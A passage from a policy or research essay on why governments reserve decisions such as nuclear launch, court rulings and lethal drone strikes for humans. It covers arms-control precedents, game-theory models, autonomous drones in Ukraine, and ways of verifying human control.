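By these ratings, nuclear launch should be the easiest decision to reserve, followed by sentencing, bail, individual attacks and campaigns. The actual order is close to this, but five cases are very few, and they differ in many ways besides discreteness. Earlier rules on weapons allow a better comparison, because governments sometimes tried two different limits on the same weapon.

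### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. Complete bans generally did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the interwar limits on submarine attacks. But they consider a weapon's military value the most important factor in whether states want a limit at all. They also judged for themselves which attempts had succeeded, so the pattern is only suggestive.

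The ban on blinding lasers looks like the closest precedent for autonomous weapons. The parties to the CCW adopted it as a protocol in October 1995, before any army had made much use of such weapons, and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic (2015) recommended the process as a model. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". There is no sharp physical boundary between dazzling and blinding lasers, since a laser that dazzles a soldier at a long distance may blind one at a short distance. The drafters created a clear boundary by basing the ban on the designer's intent. The Geneva group's definition of an autonomous weapon disregards intent, which makes it harder to evade but means it covers far more weapons.

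The clear line drawn by a ban on blinding laser weapons was not enough to win over the United States. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes an American delegate, Michael Matheson, who told a preparatory meeting in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian gain. Nine months later Washington accepted the protocol. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain secured narrower wording that lets armies use lasers against optical equipment and to dazzle people temporarily. The United Nations' treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. None of these four has accepted a ban on autonomous weapons.

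The rival explanation is that these states gave up very little. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva disputes this, arguing that blinding lasers had considerable military utility and that many countries had invested in them. Scharre and Lamberth agree that blinding an enemy would be useful, but note that an army can get much the same effect from a laser that dazzles. Their reading seems better, because the states gave up only the advantage of blinding lasers over dazzling ones, which are still permitted.

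Anti-personnel mines come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same weapon was first restricted and then banned, and the ban worked much better. The CCW's 1980 protocol let armies lay mines near towns only if a military target was close or they marked the minefield, and drop them from aircraft only if they recorded the mines' positions or the mines deactivated themselves. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 states signed a treaty outside the CCW, promising "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Its members had destroyed more than 53 million by 2022.

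The clearer line explains only part of the improvement. States chose whether to join the ban, and many that joined were probably giving up weapons they no longer expected to need. Clarity also does little to explain why they joined, because campaigners had sought the same simple ban at the CCW in 1995, when only 14 states supported it. Over the next two years, the campaign grew, Canada offered to host a treaty conference, and supporters left the CCW, where opponents had a veto.

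The mine ban covers mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. Members may still use mines that a soldier detonates on command, which leave the decision to a human. The ban also exempts anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that kill anyone who tries to move them.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat they see from Russia, not because of any doubt about what the treaty prohibited.

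The negotiators of the treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, repeated the mine treaty's formula of "never under any circumstances", and 94 states signed in 2008. Governments could have set a maximum failure rate instead, since the main harm comes from bomblets that fail to explode and later kill civilians. In the Kosovo war, American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 bomblets. A failure rate of 5% would leave 19,000 of those unexploded, and a rate of 1% would still leave 3,800.

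The treaty's compromises are in its definition of a cluster munition. A munition escapes the ban if it has fewer than ten bomblets, each weighs more than four kilograms, each can detect and engage a single target, and each has electronic mechanisms to destroy and to deactivate itself. Australia made sure that these criteria exempted an artillery shell it owned, which releases two anti-tank bomblets. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the treaty really bans "some cluster munitions, but not all", but that it is stronger because it appears to ban them all. The exemption is awkward for campaigners against autonomous weapons, because a bomblet's ability to find its own target helps to make it lawful under this treaty.

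By 2022, 123 states had signed or joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 29 had destroyed their stockpiles, and no member had used the weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine. The convention's success may owe as much to the earlier ban on landmines as to its wording, since many of the same organisations led both campaigns and already had a template.

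### Clear lines that stalled and vague ones that passed

These precedents show that drafters can partly create a clear boundary where the technology offers none, so the lack of a natural line is a weaker excuse for the stalemate in Geneva than it seems. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is almost as simple as "no gas" and needs no numerical limits on time or area, yet the expert group never agreed to it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, although its line is even clearer.

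A court judgment is about as discrete as a public decision can be, and the rules that reserve it for judges have spread easily. Outright bans on algorithmic input are rare, although a court could draw a clear line by keeping risk scores out of the case file. France and Brazil have adopted narrow rules of roughly this kind. This weakens the usual defence of the hypothesis, which would be that a judge's reliance on a score is a matter of degree, as the trouble with Wisconsin's "determinative" test shows. Most other courts and legislatures could adopt similar rules, but many of them think the scores are useful.

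Sentencing also weakens the case for low frequency, one of the five features. Courts hand down very many sentences, yet the decision was still reserved for judges. Low frequency seems to matter more for keeping a reservation than for adopting one, because a judge with 40 cases in a morning has more reason to rely on software than a president who may never face a launch decision.

The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on "major military operations" presents the opposite difficulty. If American and Chinese officers played Schelling's game by separately listing the past year's major operations, their lists would surely differ, and they might not even agree on whether a thousand strikes in a day are one operation or a thousand. A human could approve the whole campaign once and leave every strike to machines. The two leaders nevertheless reached the understanding, if Scott Bessent's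 account in AsiaOne is right. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a firmer example of a vague standard that a government adopted and kept.

Diplomats can reach agreement by settling on a focal point, which works because everyone expects the same thing. Vague wording can also make agreement easier, because each side can accept its own reading without finding out what the others expect. Those readings conflict later, when somebody does something that one government considers a breach and the other does not.

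### What a clear boundary achieves

Some pledges are easy to state mainly because they cover a clearly bounded decision. In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan calls human control over nuclear use a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". He could not have described limits on search times for loitering munitions that way, because search time is a matter of degree.

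A clear boundary only partly explains why governments agree to reserve a decision for humans. The best evidence that it matters is that China accepted the Lima wording, which names a single decision, after declining the wider text in Seoul. But the setting had also changed, and three Western powers had already adopted the wider wording. Governments also gave up little by reserving nuclear launch and court rulings, since hardly anyone wanted to automate them, so we can't tell from these two successes how much the clear boundary contributed. A reasonable guess is that a clear boundary helps governments that are already nearly willing to agree and does little to persuade the rest.

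The effect on behaviour is more mixed. A breach of a discrete pledge is at least recognisable, provided that outsiders can see it, and members of the mine and cluster munitions treaties mostly changed what they kept in their arsenals. For decisions that rely on AI, though, a sharp boundary has a drawback that it did not have in those treaties. Negotiators draw it around a nuclear launch or a court sentence by leaving out the steps that lead up to the decision. If they widen the pledge to include those steps, they again have to argue about how much AI involvement is too much.

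## Costs, rivalry and the number of parties who must agree

Governments gave up little when they reserved nuclear launch and court rulings for humans, while a rule on autonomous weapons could take something away from armies that are already at war. That difference may explain the record better than the clarity of the boundary does.

### What autonomy is worth under jamming

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and a jammer can drown out the pilot's signal with its own. A drone that loses the signal does what it was programmed to do in that case. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that faces Russian drones programmed to return to the last place they had a stable signal. The unit switches its jammer on and off, so the drones circle until they run out of fuel.

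Software that can steer a drone without a link to its operator raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An army needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12% success rate, and one or two at 75%. Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with such software in 2024, about 0.5% of the number it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it.

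But most of this gain is possible while still reserving the decision for a human. Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says he could not have done it without AI guidance. He chose the target himself, and the software locked onto its image. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) describes a similar Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, as well as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. No jammer can block the cable, so the pilot keeps control for as far as it reaches. In June 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor automated 95% of an engagement with a Russian drone but still left a click to the operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

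A rule that people must choose the target puts an army at a greater disadvantage when the link to a drone fails before anyone has seen the target, or when the army has no pilots to spare. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts and officials inferred from the wreckage that its operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station and pick its own target there, probably propane tanks, but that it hit a wall (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the main clues: the drones had no antennas for an operator's signal, they transmitted nothing in flight, and they carried small Nvidia computers whose code showed what they had been trained to attack. The enemy can't stop such a drone by jamming its link or hunting its pilot, because it operates without them.

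Jamming pushes armies toward autonomy. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes a Ukrainian presidential adviser as saying that two jamming systems now protect Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. The drones that still get through guide themselves and hit the city almost at random. Some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

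Ukraine requires a person to verify the target before a strike. "I would love to operate without that restriction," Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says in SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. He also claims that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones around mid-2024 that hunted and killed Russian soldiers on their own, but Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine's former defence minister told *The New York Times* that the country has tested self-targeting systems in Crimea.

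Nuclear states have no comparable use for automated launch. In November 2026 Perry World House wrote that governments had found the idea of an algorithm that launches on its own "relatively easy to disavow" but had made no formal commitment to renounce it. Even the Lima statement is not a treaty.

Governments readily disavow automated launch because they give up little by doing so, but this does not explain why no treaty bans it. A government that sees no value in automated launch should lose nothing by accepting a binding ban either. Governments may expect negotiations on a ban to spread to inspections and to AI in warning systems, a use of AI they do want. They may also want to keep the option of automated launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build superintelligence could leave leaders less time in a crisis and tempt them to delegate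 the launch decision. It also questions whether recent assurances settle the matter for every nuclear power.

### Why governments wait

Governments mostly regulate weapons that somebody already has. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work to prevent copying, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it cannot tell how close they are. It sees no reason to limit itself while it seems far ahead, and by the time it learns that others are catching up, the weapon is usually in use or close to it. An early limit appeals only to a government that suspects its lead will be short. Perry World House cites Canfil's later article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026), on a related motive, the wish to stay flexible while armies are still adopting a technology.

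Canfil's argument fits the talks in Geneva, which began when autonomous weapons were mostly a prospect and were still going on when those weapons were killing people. It fits the war in Ukraine less well. Both armies recover each other's wreckage and know that a lead may last only months, so by his reasoning both should see some value in a limit. But they are already fighting, and even a short lead can help an army take a town. The Lima statement is one of the rare early limits, probably because neither the United States nor China had a lead in automated launch that it wanted to keep.

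Perry World House argues that fast-moving technology is less of an obstacle to an agreement than people think, because armies adopt new tools slowly and an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for drones, since the manufacturer of the Ukrainian interceptor took less than a year to go from prototype to combat.

### When each side automates because the other might

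Rivalry can defeat a rule that both sides would like. In the table, two rivals each decide whether to keep a human in charge of choosing targets. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Automation is safe for its owner | It costs its owner 2 | It costs its owner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a human | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only A automates | 7, 0 | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
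| Only B automates | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Both automate | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If automation is safe for its owner, A and B face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A does better by automating whether B automates (3 rather than 0) or not (7 rather than 6). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if neither had automated.

If automation lowers its owner's payoff by 2, perhaps because the weapons sometimes attack their own side, A prefers to keep a human decision-maker as long as B does, but still automates if it expects B to automate. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a rabbit for fear that another will. Here, A should keep a human if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If automation lowers its owner's payoff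 by 4, keeping a human is better whatever the rival does, so neither side needs an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to a race for superintelligence. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The more both sides gain from mutual restraint, the less they have to trust each other. They do not extend this optimism to military AI in general, and would leave autonomous drones to separate agreements.

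Nuclear launch probably belongs in the last column for the United States. A machine that mistook sunlight for missiles could launch an attack and bring retaliation on its own country. If Russia launched an automated attack, American submarines could still retaliate on a human order. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may judge differently, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

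Drones seem closer to the first column, because their mistakes mostly harm people other than their owners. The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were Ukrainians, so the error did Russia little harm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) raises a danger that both owners would share, a rapid escalation between two automated forces. Suppose that is the only danger, and the first column's payoffs stay the same except that both sides get −1 if both automate. Each side would still do better to automate if its rival held back (7 against 6), but it would do better to hold back if it was sure its rival had automated (0 against −1). These payoffs make this a game of Chicken, in which the side that automates first has the advantage.

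Nobody has measured these payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same ranking as the first column, in a scenario where a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment. But a language model wrote the scenario after being instructed to produce that game, and the same project matched each strategic AI risk to three different games on average. Officials can also leave out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British memorandum that compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, but did not consider the possibility that neither would build one.

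Jervis expects a country that could survive being cheated to find restraint easier, because it can wait and see what its rival does. Countries' positions on autonomous weapons do not follow this pattern. Ukraine, which is fighting for survival, officially keeps a human in each strike and endorsed the voluntary text at A Coruña in 2026. The United States, which is far safer, refused to endorse it. Ukraine's need for Western support may explain its official position, but its tests suggest that military pressure is pushing it away from that position.

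### From two parties to 128

Only two governments had to agree in Lima, while any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. Suppose each party agrees with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. Two parties would then both agree with probability 0.99² ≈ 0.98, and all 128 would agree with probability 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28. To raise the probability for 128 parties to 0.98, each would have to agree with probability of about 0.9998.

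Governments do not decide independently. Allies vote together, small states follow larger ones, and diplomats rewrite a text until the likely objectors can accept it. If the 128 parties acted as ten blocs, each with a 0.99 chance of agreeing, the chance of agreement would be about 0.90. The 0.99 figure is also too high for some parties. Russia's chance of accepting a ban was probably close to zero.

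Even if the parties' decisions in the example are not independent, the chance that all of them agree to a given text can never be higher than the chance that the most reluctant one does. Adding a party can therefore lower the chance of agreement but cannot raise it, and who the parties are matters more than how many there are. If the United States and Russia had negotiated without the other 126 parties, they probably would not have produced a ban on autonomous weapons.

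Governments have also reached agreements by consensus, including the ban on blinding lasers and the mandate of November 2026. The veto seems to weaken texts more often than it prevents them. Reluctant governments also refused where none had a veto. Most nuclear states voted against the General Assembly's nuclear resolution, and only 35 countries endorsed the text at A Coruña. The veto explains why the majority cannot adopt its treaty within the CCW, but something else, such as cost or rivalry, must explain why the military powers oppose it.

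The number of parties may matter more once a rule exists. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder with more players: shared interests are harder to identify and negotiate, the group is more likely to include an unreliable government, and cheating is harder to punish. Two rivals can answer a breach in kind, but if one of a hundred members secretly fielded autonomous weapons and another responded by fielding its own, the response would also threaten the members that had kept the rule. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology, and almost anyone can afford a $100 computer.

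### Whose decision the rule protects

Another possible explanation is self-interest. Biden and Xi reserved for humans the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was theirs to make, and judges have written most of the guidance that leaves rulings to judges. A rule on lethal force would instead protect the role of officers and drone pilots, whom a political leader might prefer to do without.

China offers some support for this hypothesis. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that researchers at Georgetown University suggest China's leaders are automating the armed forces partly because they increasingly distrust their senior officers. Leaders who distrust their officers have a reason to resist any rule that makes the army depend on people who could disobey. However, the researchers inferred this motive from procurement requests, and China's military would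 have many reasons to automate even if its generals were loyal.

Other evidence weighs against self-interest as an explanation. The Pentagon has required weapons to allow for the judgment of commanders and operators since 2012, and Congress protected the role of launch crews. Legislators in Virginia and France reserved decisions for judges and other officials without gaining any power themselves. American presidents have less to fear from their officers than many leaders do, yet the United States resists a binding rule on weapons as firmly as Russia does. Self-interest may help explain why leaders and judges pledged so readily, but it does not predict well who opposes a rule on weapons.

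Judges have an interest in keeping rulings for themselves, but a backlog of cases gives courts a reason to automate them. Brazil, with more than 80 million cases waiting, has about as strong a reason as any country, yet its judicial council left the final decision to judges. Doing so gives up little of the time that automation could save. If a case takes a judge ten hours, nine to read and draft and one to decide, software that cuts the nine hours to two saves seven. Replacing the judge would save only three more.

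When there is little to decide, the savings from automation seem to outweigh the reasons for reserving the decision for a human, as with German payment orders and English fixed penalties. Parliament, not the judges, created the English procedure. In ordinary cases, judges can use AI's help and keep their authority to decide, which may be why so few have tried to keep AI out of the earlier steps. But judges save less time if they still read every document, so a court with a long backlog has a reason to let them read less.

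## Checking whether humans still decide

An army or a court that lets software take over a reserved decision saves time, and it has no reason to announce the change. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because a drone or a judge's computer looks the same whether a person or software makes the decision. The difference lies in the code or in what a person does at a desk.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) examined this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour limits on military robots. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, since inspectors could recognise most of them on sight. A ban that still allows remote control is much harder to verify. A drone that finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a "go" signal already does everything an autonomous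 weapon does except start the attack, and its owner could remove the wait with a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann think it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no such option. Even if an inspector read all the code, the army could install different software afterwards.

### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely limit their weapons because the inspections that prove compliance also teach the rival how to attack. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. A deal must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspected side becomes easier to defeat. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

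In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance it succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much more the cheat would get from success than from the collapse of the deal. S is the total value the deal saves for both sides, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

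Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, G = 20, S = 10 and k = 1. The deal can hold if the rival would detect at least 11% of unfinished attempts. If k falls to zero, the threshold rises to 25%, and k is close to zero when cheating means changing some software. This assumes that everyone learns of a successful attempt at once, which is more realistic for a battleship than for a hidden mode in a drone, so the condition is probably too optimistic for autonomous weapons.

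If G is only 5 and k is still 1, the right side is negative, so the deal can hold with no detection. Automated nuclear launch may be such a case for the United States and China.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War partly because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. Naval limits in the same period worked better because spies could count large warships. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

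Verification and secrecy conflict especially sharply in nuclear command. To show China that a person decides whether to launch, the United States would have to let Chinese officials trace an order from the warning sensors through the software, codes and radio links to the crews. Those officials would then know a good deal about how to blind the sensors or block the order.

Inspecting drones would give away less, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks only until the next software update. But that update would also make the inspection out of date. The hardware gives few clues, because the computers are ordinary commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military uses of a technology look like civilian ones and the technology is spread widely through armies and the economy. Cheap computers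 that recognise images fit that description.

### Sealed records of human commands

Since nobody can prove that a weapon is unable to act alone, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to prove, after each attack, that a person had ordered it:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that hold their identity codes.
2. The console records what the operator sees, every command, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
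3. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, converts the last stretch of the record into a short code, or hash, and adds the time.
4. The army keeps the record, and inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

If anyone changes one bit of the record, the hash no longer matches. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, so a spy who stole the whole collection would get "only strings of gibberish". This is a clever response to the problem Coe and Vaynman later described, because the army reveals almost nothing until there is a dispute, and then reveals the record of only one attack.

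A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires and receives the console's code over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, or if its box has no matching code, it probably fired autonomously.

The scheme suits large drones that fire missiles and fly home, but it fits the war in Ukraine poorly. Ukraine built roughly two million drones in 2024, many of which destroy themselves on impact, along with any box on board. Jamming also cuts the link that carries the code, so the evidence would be missing in the conditions where an army most wants autonomy. An army that meant to cheat could also build a separate stock of unregistered drones without boxes.

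A matching hash also proves only that nobody has altered the record since the attack, not that the operator thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and someone would have to watch the recordings to check that. If 1% of approvals were nominal, an inspector who viewed 100 random recordings would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who viewed 300 would have a 95% chance. But each recording would show a foreign inspector how the army's sensors perform in combat. Gubrud and Altmann would open records only when there was evidence of a violation, which would protect the army's secrets but miss most nominal approvals.

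Most later proposals have focused on things that are easier to observe. Scharre and Lamberth, who wrote a history of arms control, suggested limiting the physical features of weapons or their visible behaviour instead of their software. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check what a developer had trained. That might work for the largest models, but a network that recognises trucks needs far less computing power, and inspectors could not tell from its training who approves the strike.

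Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful in a shorter piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* They argued that records, inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating, and they expected that armies could not hide the large trials a powerful autonomous weapon needs. Ukraine's experience suggests that armies can hide trials of small weapons. The public knows about Ukraine's reported trial of ten self-targeting drones mainly because a manufacturer talked about it.

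### Investigating after an attack

Investigators can learn a lot from wreckage without anyone's permission. The missing antennas on the drones from the Zaporizhzhia attack, for example, are strong evidence that no operator chose the final target. But an antenna does not prove that a human chose the target, because the drone may have attacked alone after its operator lost the link or switched it to another mode. A government that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could therefore fit every drone with a cheap radio.

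A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can attack with or without an operator. The panel described what the drone was programmed to do but did not establish whether any particular attack happened without a human command, and nobody has settled the question since.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions let members start inquiries into suspected violations, and a monitoring group run by campaigners checks compliance independently. These methods work reasonably well because a mine in the ground is itself the violation. They would work less well for autonomous weapons, because the damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person decided to carry it out. An investigator would need the attacker's records, and an attacker without a treaty obligation can refuse to hand them over.

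### Disclosure, visits and hotlines

Confidence-building measures require less of governments. Some governments already publish their doctrine, as the Pentagon does with Directive 3000.09, and a rival can at least notice when the text changes. Parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons, though they don't have to publish the results. An army could go further and invite foreign observers to a trial in which a weapon loses its communications link and breaks off the attack. The observers would see that the weapon can behave this way, but they still wouldn't know which software it would carry in a war.

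Exchange visits have worked even in nuclear warning. At the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would misread the year 2000, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado to prevent a panic over a false alarm. They met in a room set up for the purpose, away from the main warning centre, so the United States exposed little. A similar visit today might reassure Chinese officers that American crews still check warnings, but the hosts would choose what to show, and a crew could behave differently after the guests left.

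Hotlines are for emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their normal channels were. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on telegraph messengers. During the 1967 Middle East war, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged ship, not to join the fighting. Soviet forces could see those flights for themselves, but a hotline is less useful for claims that the other side cannot check. It also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

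### What the US-China channel provides

The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 belong with these measures. Lonergan quotes Scott Bessent describing the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both arrangements in almost the same words as the White House, so they are better documented than the later understanding in Shenzhen. The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

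EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the talks to cover human authority over consequential decisions, but China's summary did not list it. The think tank IAPS, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, had proposed a fuller version with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. The announced version includes only some of this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. This seems right, since officials who have never spoken are unlikely to trust each other's first alert.

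Suppose an American patrol boat fires on a Chinese ship because its software misread the ship's movements. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent a war. But Washington would also be admitting that no human had decided to fire, which a government has some reason to avoid. Beijing could not easily tell whether the message was true, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same words. The channel does not verify the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding, because neither government has to show the other that a person decides anything.

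### Reports to Congress

A government can show its legislature secrets that it would never show a rival, so the trade-off between transparency and security is much milder in domestic oversight, which is where the United States has gone furthest. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has also asked to be told about waivers of the senior reviews.

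With these reports, a committee could notice that the Pentagon was waiving the reviews routinely, or that it had approved a weapon for a purpose nobody had mentioned in a hearing. It could then question officials or cut funding, powers that no foreign government has.

But the Pentagon writes the reports, and the public may never read the important parts. A weapon that the department classifies as semi-autonomous needs no senior review, so there may be no approval or waiver to report, even if its operators accept every target it suggests. The department also approves a weapon only once, while the human role can shrink over years of use. Suppliers such as Anthropic are no better placed to notice that change. Section 1638 requires no reports on AI in nuclear command.

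### The withdrawn court orders

Courts publish dated decisions that name the person who made them, often with written reasons. This is most of what an outsider would want an army to publish. The losing side in a court case also has a strong motive to look for mistakes in the decision.

Two American federal judges whose staff had used AI withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in June, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. FedScoop reports that the errors included misquotations and references to people who were not in the case.

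Wingate replaced his order, blamed "clerical errors" and at first declined to explain further. Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, and urged them to restore the original orders to the docket so that the public could see what had happened. In letters that Grassley released on 23 October, Wingate admitted that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "as a foundational drafting assistant", and called the release of the draft "a lapse in human oversight", as Fox News quotes him. Neals blamed a law school intern.

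Both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US* (2025), but both had signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025). A judge who signs a ruling without checking whether the people in it belong to the case gives only nominal approval, and outsiders rarely see so clear an example of it.

Both judges then tightened their procedures. Neals put into writing a ban on his clerks and interns using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought this was the wrong response and that courts would gain more by learning to use the technology. The federal courts' interim guidance suggests only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary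 Committee.

The public docket worked here only because the delegation produced errors. If Perplexity had quoted everything correctly, the litigants would have had nothing to report and Grassley no reason to ask. Models now make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the same check will probably catch fewer judges who delegate too much. Appeals have a similar weakness, because a higher court examines the reasons in the ruling, and a good AI draft contains good reasons whether or not the judge thought about them. Mandatory disclosure or a dated note of the judge's provisional view would help more, though both depend on the judge's honesty.

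### Does observability predict commitments?

Observability is how far outsiders can tell whether a human reservation is being kept. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Decision | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Published policy | Warning software, launch procedures | Very low |
| Attack with a drone or munition | Wreckage, some radio signals, some doctrine | Whether an operator looked at the target | Low |
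| Approval of a new US weapon | The directive and, for Congress, reports | Classified details, later use | Moderate for Congress, low for others |
| Court ruling | Written reasons, docket, appeals | Who did the thinking | Moderate |

Ease of verification only partly explains where governments have committed to keeping decisions in human hands. It fits the courts, where human control is easiest to check. But the United States and China affirmed human control of nuclear launch, which is almost impossible to verify, while talks on autonomous weapons, which are easier to check than nuclear launch, stalled. Verification has not been the main stated objection at those talks in Geneva either. Russia, the United States and India have mostly argued that existing law is enough or that rules would be premature, though governments don't always give their real reasons.

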